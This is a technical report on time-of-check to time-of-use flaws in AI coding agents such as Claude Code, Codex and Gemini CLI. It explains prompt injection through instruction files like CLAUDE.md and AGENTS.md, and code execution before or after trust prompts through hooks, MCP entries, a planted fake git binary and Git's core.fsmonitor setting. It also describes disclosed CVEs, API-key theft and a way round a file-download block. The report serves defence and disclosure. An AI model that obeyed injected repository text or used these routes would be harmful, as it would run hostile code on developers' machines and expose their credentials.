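# Checking repository files before an AI coding agent uses them: the time-of-check to time-of-use problem

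## What coding agents take from a repository, and how a check goes out of date

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model reads a repository, edits files and runs commands on a developer's behalf. A repository is the folder that holds a software project, together with the record of its past versions. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google are coding agents. Besides source code, they take instructions for the model and settings for the agent from the repository, and some of those settings name programs to start. Anyone who can put a file into the repository can therefore affect what happens on the developer's machine.

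Developers and vendors guard against this with checks. A scanner may search the files, the developer may see a prompt about whether to trust the folder, and the agent compares file paths with its permissions as it works. A check protects the developer only if it finishes before the agent acts and covers the same file contents that the agent then uses. Many failures to meet these conditions are time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problems, a long-known type of security flaw in which a program checks something and uses it later, when it may have changed.

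### The model and the harness

A language model only produces text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, opens files, runs shell commands, applies permissions and loads stored instructions. In Anthropic's terms, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness and the model work together in Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from its built-in instructions, a list of available tools, any standing instructions it has gathered and the developer's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing a directory. If it requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer.

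So the model can only request actions, which the harness then carries out. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can access the project's files and version control state, and can run any command that the developer could type in a terminal. The harness also does a lot without any request from the model, especially at startup, which matters to anyone checking a repository.

### Two routes from a file to harm

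One way a repository can affect a coding agent is through the text its model reads. An instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, is a text file that the harness puts into the model's context. It is meant to record things like naming conventions and how to run the tests. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md at the start of every session. An attacker who can edit an instruction file can add malicious instructions to it. This is a form of prompt injection, in which hostile text redirects the model towards actions the user never asked for. Any other file the model reads, such as a README, can contain the same sort of text.

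An attack through an instruction file works only if the model follows the text and the harness permits the resulting tool call. Anthropic states that Claude Code, not the model, enforces permission rules, so an instruction file influences what the model attempts but doesn't change the rules.

The other route bypasses the model. An agent configuration file is a repository file that sets the harness's behaviour, including its permissions and the programs it starts. It can do harm by loosening a permission, since a project's settings file may list commands that the harness should run without asking. It can also start a program outright, and there are two common ways to do so:

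- A hook is a command that the harness runs at a set event, such as the start of a session or the moment before a tool call. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* notes that a project can commit its hooks to the repository, so they travel with every clone.
- An MCP server is a helper program that offers tools to the agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. For a local server, the harness reads a command and its arguments from a configuration file and starts that process on the developer's machine.

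Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) reports tests of this route. Once the user had trusted the project, Codex started an attacker-controlled process from the project's MCP configuration as soon as the project opened, without anyone using the server's tools. In Claude Code, a project setting changed where the harness looked for Git, so the harness's own routine Git calls ran a program stored in the repository. Neither case required a response from the model or an approved shell command.

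The distinction determines which defences can help. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, separates what a model is persuaded to do from what the surrounding system then allows, and points out that even a perfectly aligned model can carry out a dangerous action if nothing constrains it. Configuration is a clearer case because the model makes no decision. Even a model that resists every injected instruction cannot stop a hook that runs before the first prompt.

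An attack can combine these routes. Injected text may lead the model to edit a configuration file, which then takes effect by itself. For roughly this reason, Claude Code normally asks the user before it writes to its own settings folder, but a shell command that the user has approved can write anywhere the user can. *Vibe Check* (2026), a talk by Mindgard, a security firm that tests AI systems, sorts attacks on coding tools by what triggers them. Some need no action from the user, some need one click, and some lie dormant until a later condition is met. A check made when the folder opens may find little sign of a dormant attack.

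### The classic case

The standard example of TOCTOU is much older than coding agents. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) describes a Unix program that runs with full administrator privileges but saves data to a file that an ordinary user has named. The program should write only where that user could have written without its help, so it first checks whether the user may write to the path, say `/tmp/X`. If so, it then opens `/tmp/X` and writes the data.

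Suppose that between the two steps the user deletes `/tmp/X` and makes the same name point to the system's password file. The test has already passed for the old file, so the program opens the password file with administrator powers, and the user can write to it. Each step works as intended, but both refer to the file by name, and Unix looks up the name afresh each time. Several versions of xterm, a common terminal program, had this flaw.

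Bishop and Dilger give two conditions that must both hold for a flaw to be exploitable. The programming condition is that a program has an interval between two operations, and the later one relies on an assumption that the earlier one established. The environmental condition is that an attacker can invalidate the assumption during that interval. If the attacker could not alter the directory containing the file, the interval would still exist, but nobody could exploit it.

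They also put the environmental condition into a formula. Let w(I, f) be true if some untrusted user can change what the name f refers to during the interval I. For a file f inside nested directories d₁ to dₙ,

w(I, d₁/d₂/…/dₙ/f) = w(I, d₁) ∨ w(I, d₂) ∨ … ∨ w(I, dₙ) ∨ w(I, f)

where ∨ means "or". A single replaceable directory anywhere along the path is enough to make the whole name untrustworthy.

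Besides redirecting a name, an attacker can break the assumption by altering the file itself. If a program is about to overwrite a file, its old contents do not matter, but Bishop and Dilger observe that changing the contents is enough when the program is going to read the file. The harness reads instruction and configuration files, so an attacker can exploit them with an ordinary edit.

The definition in MITRE's *CWE-367*, the entry for this flaw in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers both kinds of change. A product checks the state of a resource before using it, but that state can change between the check and the use in a way that invalidates the result. One of the catalogue's real examples resembles the coding agent's situation. A browser's sandbox process verified an add-on file, but an attacker could replace the file before it ran. MITRE says that shortening the gap between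 the check and the use can make an attack harder but "will not fix the problem".

The design of a coding agent almost guarantees the programming condition, since something inspects the files and the harness loads them afterwards. The environmental condition is less obvious. In the Unix example, the attacker had an account on the same computer. With a repository, the untrusted parties include anyone whose changes can reach the working folder. A contributor's commit arrives with the next update from the shared copy. A build script rewrites files as it runs, and the agent itself edits files, possibly under the influence of injected text. Even a routine switch to another branch (a separate line of development) changes the files during a conversation.

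### Three checks and their exposure windows

The exposure window for a file is the time from the moment of the check to the moment the agent uses the file:

exposure window = time of use − time of check

The time of check here is when the checker reads the file, which may be well before it delivers a verdict. Each use of the file has its own window between check and use. Claude Code, for example, reads the CLAUDE.md file in a project's main folder at the start of a session, and reads it from disk again each time after it condenses a long conversation to save space. A single morning scan may therefore be seconds old at the first read and several hours old at a later one.

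Three checks matter most for coding agents, and their windows differ enormously.

An automatic scan searches the repository for suspicious settings or text. Datadog Security Labs publishes such a search for agent configuration and startup controls, but warns that its results are places to investigate and that an empty result proves nothing. It also advises inspecting the exact revision that will run. A scan of yesterday's revision, however thorough, leaves a day in which the files could have changed.

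When a user opens a folder, a trust prompt asks whether they trust its contents. Vendors use this prompt to try to set the agent-level trust boundary, the point from which repository contents may instruct the model or cause code to run. In an untrusted folder, according to Google's *Trusted Folders*, Gemini CLI does not load the project's environment files or custom commands and does not connect to MCP servers. Claude Code holds back some of what the repository supplies, including the project's own list of pre-approved commands, and has a separate approval prompt for the servers in a project's MCP file. Claude Code normally saves the user's trust answer for the directory, which is a weakness because the directory's contents keep changing. A developer who trusted a folder in March may still be relying on that answer in October, and probably did not read every file before giving it.

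The harness's own permission check has the shortest window. When the model requests a file, the harness compares the path with its rules and then opens the file, usually within a fraction of a second. This is the same problem as in the Unix example. When Claude Code opens a file, it confirms that the path still leads to the location it approved, which guards against a redirected path. This does not confirm that the contents are the same ones someone reviewed.

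### Order failure and identity failure

A check can fail to protect the developer in two ways, and an invented repository called *parcel-rates* shows both. It holds a program for calculating postage, an AGENTS.md file, an agent configuration file and a script named `setup.sh`. The configuration file defines one hook, which runs `setup.sh` whenever a session starts. The developer's company scans every new clone, and the scan takes twenty seconds. For simplicity, the example leaves out the trust prompt and assumes the developer has already accepted the folder where the clone goes.

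| Time | Order failure | Identity failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The clone arrives with a hostile `setup.sh`, and the scan starts | The clone arrives with a harmless `setup.sh`, and the scan starts |
| 10:00:06 | The developer opens the agent, and the hook runs the script | |
| 10:00:12 | The scanner reads the script | The scanner reads the script |
| 10:00:20 | The scanner rejects the repository | The scanner passes the repository |
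| 10:30:00 | | An update replaces `setup.sh` with a hostile version |
| 10:31:12 | | The developer opens the agent, and the hook runs the new script |

An order failure occurs when a file is used before the check gives its verdict. In the middle column, the scanner judged the right file correctly, but its verdict came fourteen seconds after the hook ran. No file changed at any point. The exposure window was minus six seconds, but an order failure can also have a positive window. If the hook had run at 10:00:15, after the scanner read the script but before it gave a verdict, the window would have been plus three seconds and the damage would have been the same.

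In an identity failure, the check happens before the use but covers different contents. The scanner in the right-hand column finished half an hour before the developer opened the agent, and its result was correct for the script it read. The hook then ran a different script with the same name. The window between check and use was thirty-one minutes, but its length matters less than the update that happened during it.

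Only the identity failure strictly meets MITRE's definition of TOCTOU, which requires that the resource can change between check and use. People in the field use the term more loosely. For example, Rashidi describes a now-patched Claude Code flaw as a TOCTOU-type race, but it is an order failure in this report's terms, because project code could run before the user had accepted the trust prompt. The looser usage does little harm as long as nobody assumes that one remedy fixes both kinds of failure.

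Making the agent wait for the scanner would have stopped the attack at 10:00:06 but not the one at 10:31:12. Preventing any changes to the repository copy after cloning would have stopped the later attack, but the earlier one would still have succeeded because its script was malicious from the start.

Identity is also easy to define too narrowly. In *parcel-rates*, the update changed `setup.sh` but not the configuration file. If the company had recorded a content hash of the configuration file (a short value computed from its bytes that changes if the bytes change), the hash at 10:31:12 would have matched the one at 10:00:20, and the hook would have run. Codex has a safeguard with this limit. It hashes the definition of each command hook, except hooks in centrally managed settings, and skips new or changed hooks until the user has reviewed them. Datadog Security Labs points out that this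 approval does not cover the contents of the scripts and other files the definition refers to.

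## Listing what the agent reads and runs, and when

A check can cover only the files someone thought to include. In *parcel-rates*, hashing only the configuration file would have missed the new `setup.sh`. The first step in securing a coding agent is therefore to list what it reads and runs, with one row per input. Each row records what the input can do, when the harness reads or runs it, and who can change it. The "when" column gives the end of the exposure window. The "who" column shows whether an untrusted party can change the input before its use, which is Bishop and Dilger's environmental condition.

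### What to list

Instruction files can have names other than `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`. Claude Code also reads `CLAUDE.local.md`, meant for one developer's private notes, and the files in `.claude/rules/`. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex looks in each folder for `AGENTS.override.md`, then `AGENTS.md`, then any fallback names in the user's configuration. Gemini CLI reads `GEMINI.md` by default, but a settings file can substitute other names, according to Google's *Provide context with GEMINI.md files*. A search for the usual names can therefore miss a file that the harness treats as instructions.

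Settings files need a separate row for each thing they control, such as permissions, environment values, MCP servers and hooks. A repository may contain several of these files. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex loads every `.codex/config.toml` from the project's top folder down to the folder where the user starts it. If the files conflict, Codex uses the value from the one closest to the starting folder. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists keys that Codex ignores in project files, including those that set the model provider.

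In Claude Code, hooks can be defined outside the settings files. A skill (a set of instructions for one kind of task, loaded when needed) can define hooks that stay active for the rest of the session once someone invokes the skill. Plugins and the definitions of subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) can also include hooks.

Custom command files can contain shell commands, though they are easy to mistake for plain text. *The Repo Ran First* (Gabay, 2026) describes how the harness runs these shell commands and inserts their output into the prompt before the model sees anything. In OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, a project can replace the built-in `/init` command with its own version, and the menu looks identical. Claude Code marks the replacement "(project)" and requires a trusted folder, but the command file can pre-approve the shell commands it contains.

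Environment files such as `.env` hold named values for programs to read. A Gemini CLI settings file can refer to environment variables, which the harness fills in as it loads the settings, so an unchanged file can have a different effect. Claude Code gives session hooks a file for storing values, and runs that file's contents as shell code before each Bash command.

Some programs start without the agent's involvement. Visual Studio Code can run a project task when a folder opens, and a development container's definition can specify commands to run when the container is created or starts. The code editor Cursor has a hook that runs outside any agent session whenever a workspace opens, and that can add plugins to load.

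Some settings in `.git/config` name programs for Git to run, such as a helper that reports changed files. The `.git` folder can also hold Git hooks, which run at events like a checkout. An ordinary clone copies neither the settings nor the hooks from the remote repository, but an archive or a shared folder may include both, and any program running under the developer's account can edit them later.

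### Datadog's tests of Codex and Claude Code

Hooks were already a known danger when Datadog Security Labs published its tests in August 2026. Codex had stopped loading project hooks from untrusted folders in version 0.122.0, introduced a review of hook definitions in version 0.129.0, and added a full review screen at startup in version 0.131.0. The researchers therefore looked for ways a trusted repository could run code before the first prompt without declaring a hook, and they found one in each tool they tested.

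In Codex, an entry in the project's MCP configuration file, `.codex/config.toml`, named Python as the program and a script in the repository as its argument. Codex ran the script when it opened the trusted project. Codex applies a second review to hooks but not to MCP servers, so the trust prompt was the only barrier.

In Claude Code, the researchers used the search path, the ordered list of folders where the system looks for a program called by name alone. A project's `.claude/settings.json` can set environment variables, including the search path, for the session and the processes it starts. The researchers put a folder from the repository at the front of the list and placed a script named `git` in it. At startup, Claude Code calls Git by name to gather information about the repository, so it ran the script. The script recorded the call and then passed it to the real Git, which let Claude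 Code continue normally. The repository contained no hooks, skills or MCP servers, so a reviewer who looked only for those would have missed the script.

Datadog argues that any list of dangerous environment variables that projects are forbidden to set will stay incomplete. `BASH_ENV` has no effect until a compatible Bash shell starts, and `NODE_OPTIONS` and `PYTHONPATH` have none until Node.js and Python start. What a variable can do depends on the program that reads it, and any program can treat a value as something to execute. A complete list would have to cover every program that the agent, the build or the tests might start. It is safer to list in the inventory every environment value that the repository sets, and to question any value without a known purpose.

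These demonstrations covered only one route per tool, so they don't establish what else runs at startup. Both are simple enough for a security team to repeat on the tool versions it uses.

### Reading continues after startup

Claude Code has an event called InstructionsLoaded, which fires when the harness puts a CLAUDE.md or rules file into the model's context. Anthropic lists five reasons for a load, and only the first is tied to the start of a session:

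- `session_start`: Claude Code loads the instruction files in the working folder and in every folder above it, including folders outside the repository.
- `nested_traversal`: It loads a subfolder's CLAUDE.md once the model reads, writes or edits another file in that subfolder.
- `path_glob_match`: It loads a rules file that has a path pattern when the model works on a matching file.
- `include`: It loads a file that another instruction file imports. Imports can chain up to four hops deep.
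- `compact`: It reloads instructions after compaction, the condensing of a long conversation. The project's main file returns at once, while those in subfolders wait until the model next works there.

Suppose *parcel-rates* has a subfolder for foreign postage with its own CLAUDE.md. If a scan runs at 9:00 and a session starts at 9:01, the window for the main CLAUDE.md is one minute. The agent loads the nested file only when the model first opens a file in that subfolder. If that happens at 14:00, the window for the nested file is five hours.

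Settings and hooks can also take effect after a session starts. Claude Code triggers an event when a configuration file changes during a session, and a hook can stop the change from taking effect, which implies that edits otherwise apply to the running session. A SessionStart hook runs again when the user resumes or clears a conversation, and after compaction.

Codex loads instructions more simply. According to OpenAI, it builds its chain of instructions once per run, taking at most one file per folder from the project's top folder down to the working folder. By default, it stops adding files when their combined size reaches 32 KiB. A Git pull during a session does not change the instructions already loaded, although the model can still open the new AGENTS.md like any other file.

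Gemini CLI behaves more like Claude Code. When a tool touches a file or folder, the harness looks for `GEMINI.md` files there and in the folders above, up to a trusted root. The user can also force a fresh read of them all. (Google ended access for consumer accounts in June 2026, as Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* explains, but Google (2026) kept the tool available through paid API keys.)

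Cursor's *Rules* describes four ways a rule can enter the context: always, when a matching file is in context, when the user mentions the rule, or when the model judges from the rule's description that it is relevant. Nobody can predict from the file alone when the last kind will load. According to Cursor's documentation, nested AGENTS.md files apply when the agent works in their folders, but users have reported otherwise. ezhsergei (2025) reported that only the top-level file loaded, while the forum thread *Cursor loads all rules from all folders in monorepo* concerns the opposite problem. The first report relies on asking the agent what it had loaded, which is weak evidence, and the two may involve different versions. Still, any entry in the "when" column that is based only on documentation is provisional.

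### Who can write before the next use

Each input needs a list of the people and programs that can change it between the check and the next use. Five kinds of writer account for most cases:

- A `git pull` or a change of branch can replace any file under version control, usually between sessions but sometimes during one. Gabay notes that in Claude Code and Gemini CLI, a malicious hook that arrives this way can run in a folder the user trusted earlier. Files meant to stay private, such as `CLAUDE.local.md`, are no exception, because Git's ignore list doesn't stop a contributor from committing one deliberately.
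- A dependency's install step often runs between the scan of a new clone and the first session. It can write wherever the developer can, including `.git/config` and the home folder. Datadog Security Labs cites three malicious npm packages that planted SessionStart hooks for Claude Code, which ran each time the developer reopened the project.
- A build or test run has the same reach, and the agent itself may start it in the middle of a session.
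- A second agent in the same folder can edit files that the first has yet to load. Worktrees, which are separate checkouts of one repository, keep the agents' source files apart. They do not separate Claude Code's auto memory, the notes that the model writes for its own later use, because Anthropic stores one set for all worktrees of a repository.
- The agent itself can change its future instructions, often with the vendor's encouragement. OpenAI's *Customization* advises users to have the agent update AGENTS.md after a correction, so that later sessions inherit the fix. Injected text could use the same path to outlast the session in which the model read it.

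Instruction files can also change during startup, because a hook or MCP server that runs before the first prompt can rewrite a file that the harness reads later.

### Confirming the inventory with a trace

Tracing the agent as it works in a harmless repository can test the draft list. The agent should be the same version that the developers use, and it should run on a disposable machine without credentials.

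1. Create a repository with one example of each input. Put a different made-up word in each instruction file, and let every hook, server and task call a script that only logs its own name and the time.
2. Record file opens and process starts across the whole machine, using the audit system (`auditd`) or an eBPF-based tool on Linux, or Process Monitor on Windows.
3. Open the folder, answer the trust prompt and wait a minute before typing anything.
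4. Send a prompt, have the agent edit a file in a subfolder, compact the conversation, pull a change, and finally close and resume the session. Note the time of each step.
5. Compare the records with the draft, and add a row for anything unexpected.

The record of file opens should include failed attempts. An attacker could supply a file that the harness tries to open but doesn't find, so that file needs a row in the list. An open does not prove that the text reached the model, since a search tool may open hundreds of files and use few. The made-up words help show whether it did. Gemini CLI can display the full text of the instructions it has loaded, and Simplified Guide demonstrates a Codex debugging command that prints the input the model would receive. File traces also miss later uses of text that the harness already holds in memory.

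A record of process starts misses code that loads into a process already running. OpenCode, for instance, imports a project's plugins at startup, and Gabay points out that the import alone runs their code. A record limited to the agent's child processes also misses tasks that the editor or a container service starts. For each process, Datadog Security Labs recommends considering its ancestry, full program path, working folder, environment and timing together, because normal Git and MCP activity makes any one of these signals noisy by itself. The full path would expose the false `git`, which has an ordinary name.

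The agent's own logs have gaps as well. The InstructionsLoaded event does not fire when Claude Code reads AGENTS.md directly, so a log built on that event can omit the project's main instructions. Any trace also misses inputs whose triggers do not occur during the test, so the steps include compaction and a resumed session.

### An inventory for Claude Code 2.1.309

An inventory needs to include the agent's version number because an update can change which files the agent reads. In September 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* still stated that Claude Code did not read AGENTS.md. Since version 2.1.277, Claude Code reads that file by default if no project CLAUDE.md, in any of its forms, exists in the working folder or above it. In a repository with only an AGENTS.md, the update made Claude Code start reading a previously ignored file as instructions, even though nobody had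 edited the repository.

The table assumes a trusted folder and default settings. Most rows follow Anthropic's documentation, but the search-path entry comes from Datadog's test of an earlier version and needs a new trace. In the table, "agent" includes a second agent in the same folder.

| Input | What it can do | When it is read or run | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `CLAUDE.md` and `CLAUDE.local.md` in the working folder or above, with their imports | Instruct the model | Session start; the project's main file again after compaction | Pull, install step, build, agent; outside the repository, anyone with write access there |
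| `CLAUDE.md` in subfolders; rules with a path pattern | Instruct the model | When the model works in the subfolder or on a matching file | Pull, install step, build, agent |
| `AGENTS.md` | Instruct the model | Session start if no project `CLAUDE.md` takes its place; in subfolders, when the model opens a file there | The same, plus anyone who adds or deletes a `CLAUDE.md` |
| Auto memory | Instruct the model | First 200 lines or 25 KB of the index at session start; other notes on demand | Agent, sessions in other worktrees, install step, build |
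| `.claude/settings.json` and `.claude/settings.local.json` | Loosen permissions; set environment values, including the search path | Session start; edits may apply during a session | Pull, install step, build, agent |
| Hooks and the scripts they call | Run commands as the user | At set events, such as session start, resumption and tool calls | Pull, install step, build, agent |
| `.mcp.json` and the server programs | Start programs; offer tools to the model | Usually session start, after approval of the server | Pull, install step, build, agent |
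| Skills and custom commands | Instruct the model; run shell commands; add hooks | When the user or the model invokes them | Pull, install step, build, agent |
| Session environment file | Run shell code | Before each Bash command | Hooks for session start, setup, and changes of folder or file |
| Git, its settings and its hooks | Run programs named by the search path or by Git's settings | Startup and later Git commands | For the search path, anyone who can edit the settings; for `.git`, install step, build or agent, but not an ordinary pull |
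| Editor and container tasks | Run commands outside Claude Code | When the folder opens, or the container is created or started | Pull, install step, build, agent |

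## Finding what runs before the trust prompt

When Datadog Security Labs tested Codex and Claude Code, the repository's code ran after the developer had trusted the folder. Some flaws instead allow pre-trust execution, in which repository-controlled code or settings take effect before the user has answered the trust prompt. A developer who declines the prompt may already be too late to prevent this.

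Some complaints about trust prompts concern the wording rather than when code runs. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes a test at the security firm Check Point in which a project's SessionStart hook opened the calculator, but only after Donenfeld and Vanunu had accepted the prompt. They objected that the prompt mentioned running files "with your permission", which led them to expect another question before any command ran. Anthropic responded in August 2025 with a clearer warning. That is a sensible fix for a misleading prompt, but no wording can help if the code runs before the user answers.

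### Fixed orderings and true races

In *37 Vulnerabilities Exposed Across 15 AI IDEs*, a summary of Mindgard's conference talk, Enyioha calls these flaws "initialization race conditions". The vendor has built a defence, but it takes effect too late.

The word "race" is misleading here because the order is fixed. The program always takes the dangerous step before the trust decision, so the attacker needs no luck with timing, and a careful user is no safer than a hasty one. The scan of *parcel-rates*, by contrast, was in a true race with the developer, who opened the agent six seconds after cloning. The scan and the developer proceeded independently, and the outcome depended on which was first. A developer who had waited half a minute would have seen the scanner's verdict before opening the agent.

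The events in each case below appear to happen in a fixed order. The closest to a race is a Claude Code flaw in which a program started while the trust prompt was on the screen. But the harness did not wait for an answer, and the program was running before anyone could have read the prompt.

If an agent always takes a dangerous step before the user makes the trust decision, one test run is usually enough to reveal it, provided the run uses the right feature. A true race can go undetected through many runs. A faster check makes a race harder to exploit, but it doesn't fix a step that always comes too early. The vendor has to move that step after the decision.

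### Settings that took effect too early

Gemini CLI's project settings can name a discovery command, which the harness runs to list the project's custom tools. According to Enyioha, the harness read the settings and ran the command during startup, before showing the trust prompt. Choosing "Don't trust" did not stop the process that had already started. Google told users in its documentation to turn on folder trust for protection, but the command ran before folder trust applied. Enyioha gives neither the affected versions nor the date of a fix, so a team that relies on Gemini CLI has to test its own version.

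Automated runs have a related problem because nobody is there to answer a prompt. BoostSecurity describes how an attacker could change the same settings file in a pull request (a proposed change to a project) and have the command run when an automated review job started Gemini CLI. Google's advisory, reproduced by Corgea with the maximum severity score of 10.0, concerns malicious environment variables in such jobs. Gemini CLI used to trust the folder automatically when it ran without a user. It now requires explicit trust before it processes the project's configuration, and Google warned that pipelines that relied on the old behaviour would stop loading their project settings.

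Three sets of Claude Code flaws had the same cause. The first is CVE-2025-59536 (a CVE number identifies an entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities). Claude Code let a project's settings file approve the MCP servers defined by the same project, so that teammates could share tools without setting them up by hand. Donenfeld and Vanunu tested this with a repository whose "server" was again the calculator. When they started Claude Code, the harness read the approval and opened the calculator on top of the trust prompt. Anthropic had by then improved the prompt to warn about MCP commands, but the program launched before the user had answered it. The researchers reported the flaw on 3 September 2025. Anthropic fixed it on 22 September by making servers wait for the user's approval regardless of the project's settings, and published the CVE on 3 October. BeyondMachines gives 1.0.111 as the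 fixed version.

CVE-2026-21852 could expose a user's API key, the secret that identifies their account, without running any code from the repository. A project's settings could change the address to which Claude Code sent its model requests. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that Claude Code sent several requests before they had answered the trust prompt, and each contained the full key. A malicious repository could therefore direct the key to an attacker's server. The key might also give the attacker access to files that a whole team had stored with Anthropic. The service blocked direct downloads of uploaded files, but the researchers got around this by asking Claude to make a copy, which they could download. A user who opened a malicious repository would have needed to revoke the key even if they declined the prompt.

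The researchers reported the key theft on 28 October 2025. Anthropic fixed it by holding back all requests until the user had accepted the prompt. Published dates for the fix conflict. Donenfeld and Vanunu date it to 28 December, while BeyondMachines says it came in version 2.0.65 in January 2026. But a later version, 2.0.71, was apparently available by 16 December. A security team should therefore check the version number rather than the date of the last update.

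*Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, Nizry's write-up for the code-analysis company Sonar, describes two problems fixed by version 2.0.71, as well as the third set of flaws. In the first problem, a project setting named a script for supplying the API key, and Claude Code ran that script at startup, before showing the trust prompt. In the second, a hook in the project's settings could also run before the prompt. These findings are more serious than Check Point's hook test, because in that test the user had already said yes.

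Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* describes a similar flaw in the worktree feature of Cursor's command-line agent. When the developer started the agent with the worktree option, Cursor created a fresh checkout. Because the checkout had no build output, Cursor ran a setup step that read a configuration file from the repository and passed its contents directly to a shell. Cursor showed the trust prompt only afterwards. The configuration file was under version control, so developers received it when they cloned the repository.

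The setup step also ran outside Cursor's sandbox, even when the user had switched the sandbox on. Manifold Security reported the flaw on 20 July 2026, and on 23 July Cursor released build 2026.07.23-e383d2b, which delays the step until the user accepts the trust prompt. Manifold published its findings on 10 August. According to Manifold, the step still runs outside the sandbox once the user has trusted the folder.

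### Repository contents that changed the gate's answer

A trust prompt can also fail because the harness reads the repository to decide whether to show the prompt. Two Claude Code advisories from spring 2026 describe flaws of this kind.

The first appears in OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database. At startup, Claude Code worked out its permission mode from all the settings files, including the project's own, before deciding whether to show the trust prompt. If a repository selected `bypassPermissions`, the mode that skips permission checks, Claude Code omitted the prompt. The session then began in a permissive mode without the user's agreement. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.53, and the advisory followed in March.

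The second flaw involved `commondir`, a file in a Git worktree that points to the main repository's data. Claude Code followed this pointer when checking whether a folder was trusted, presumably so that a worktree could share its main project's trust. OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026) explains that Claude Code did not validate the file's contents. An attacker who knew or guessed the path of a folder the victim had already trusted could make `commondir` point there, and Claude Code would then skip the prompt and run the malicious repository's hooks. The flaw affected versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 and was fixed in 2.1.84. Anthropic published the advisory on 24 April 2026.

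It is less clear how the pointer file would reach a victim. The advisory describes the victim cloning the malicious repository, but Crosley (2026), in *The Repo Shouldn't Get to Vote on Its Own Trust*, says the file is in the `.git` folder, which an ordinary clone does not copy. The attack may have relied on an unusual folder layout or another means of delivery.

Crosley traces both flaws to one mistake, which was letting other information affect a trust decision that should depend only on the folder's path, the user's answer and the record of earlier answers, which Claude Code keeps outside the repository. Crosley also advises against trusting a broad parent folder such as `~/Projects`, since any project that the harness wrongly treats as inside it would inherit the trust.

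### GitSpawn and the Git configuration flaw

A coding agent usually runs Git at startup to learn which branch the project is on and which files have changed. Some settings in the repository's `.git/config` name programs for Git to run. One of them, `core.fsmonitor`, names a helper that reports changed files so that Git doesn't have to examine every file in a large project. Git runs this helper during ordinary operations such as `git status` and `git diff`, so an agent that runs these commands in an unfamiliar folder can start a program chosen by an attacker.

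Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security published this attack on 1 September 2026 under the name GitSpawn, and reported eight flaws in seven coding agents. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) gives the timing for several of these flaws. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, the program ran before the user accepted the trust prompt. In Qwen Code it ran before the user logged in, and in Grok Build it ran at the first keystroke. The harness itself called Git, so the permission check for the model's tool calls never applied, and the program ran outside the agent's sandbox.

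#### Why an ordinary clone does not carry the setting

Cloning a repository copies the project's history but not the sender's Git settings, because Git writes a new `.git/config` on the developer's machine. Fetches and pulls don't transfer that file either. The malicious setting therefore has to arrive in an intact `.git` folder. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) quotes Rosales's examples of zip archives, shared drives, synchronised folders and USB sticks. All of Manifold's demonstrations used a zip archive.

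This rules out the most common way of obtaining a project, though people also send client work, job exercises and half-finished projects as archives. Someone who receives one can delete its `.git` folder before starting an agent, but this also deletes the project's history.

A bare repository buried inside another repository is an exception. A bare repository is stored without a working copy of its files, and an attacker can commit its contents, including its configuration, as ordinary files in a subfolder. Cloning the outer repository then copies them, and Git may use that configuration when a program runs Git inside the subfolder. Git 2.38, released in October 2022, added an optional setting, `safe.bareRepository`, that can block this.

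That setting does not stop GitSpawn. In *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents*, the security company grith put a harmless test program in a folder's Git configuration and ran `git status` there. The program ran with Git's standard settings and with the 2022 protection switched on, but not when the command line overrode `core.fsmonitor` with an empty value.

#### A flaw that kept coming back

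The problem is older than coding agents. Visual Studio Code stopped running Git in untrusted folders in version 1.63.1, after researchers found a flaw of this kind in 2021. Justin Steven's *Git honours embedded bare repos, and exploitation via core.fsmonitor*, published in March 2022, covered code editors and shell prompts that display the current branch. According to grith, Steven recorded that Git's developers had no plans to change how Git handled dangerous settings in a repository's configuration, so programs that call Git needed their own protections.

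Claude Code's record shows how hard that is in practice:

- Nizry found that Claude Code ran `git status` before the trust prompt. Version 2.0.34 removed that early call.
- Version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands before the prompt. Nizry's first ideas for exploiting them failed. Git would not start a pager (a program for scrolling through output) without an interactive terminal, and it needed an extra option before it would run an external comparison tool. But a repository with a signed commit could make Git's history command verify the signature, using a program that the repository's configuration named. Anthropic had fixed this by version 2.0.71, in December 2025.
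- Sonar published these findings on 30 April 2026. On 26 June, Manifold reported that `core.fsmonitor` worked against Claude Code again. Anthropic treated the report as a duplicate of one received the same day and fixed the flaw in version 2.1.196.
- On 15 July, Manifold reported a second path, through Claude Code's paid cloud review command. It used a different Git setting, which Manifold has not named, and it also worked before the user had accepted the trust prompt. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of an internal ticket. The path was still open in version 2.1.252 on 1 September.

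The type of fix may explain the second path. Nizry says the 2025 patches moved risky operations to after the prompt, whereas paddo interprets the later fix as leaving Git calls before the prompt and removing dangerous settings from individual calls. The cloud review command, which Anthropic added in version 2.1.111, made Git calls without the necessary protection. If paddo is right, any new feature that calls Git can reopen the flaw. This is an outsider's inference, based partly on Manifold's wording, but it fits the history.

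Findings from later versions are somewhat reassuring. In a test of version 2.1.259, paddo put a harmless program in a new, untrusted repository and started Claude Code in its non-interactive mode. The program did not run, although a plain `git status` in the same folder did start it. In versions 2.1.263 to 2.1.266, grith found text for command-line overrides that empty `core.fsmonitor`, disable Git hooks and turn on the protection against buried repositories. These versions therefore contain the overrides, but they may not use them in every Git call. The cloud review path may also still be open, since it relied on a different setting, so a team that uses the review command should ask Anthropic directly.

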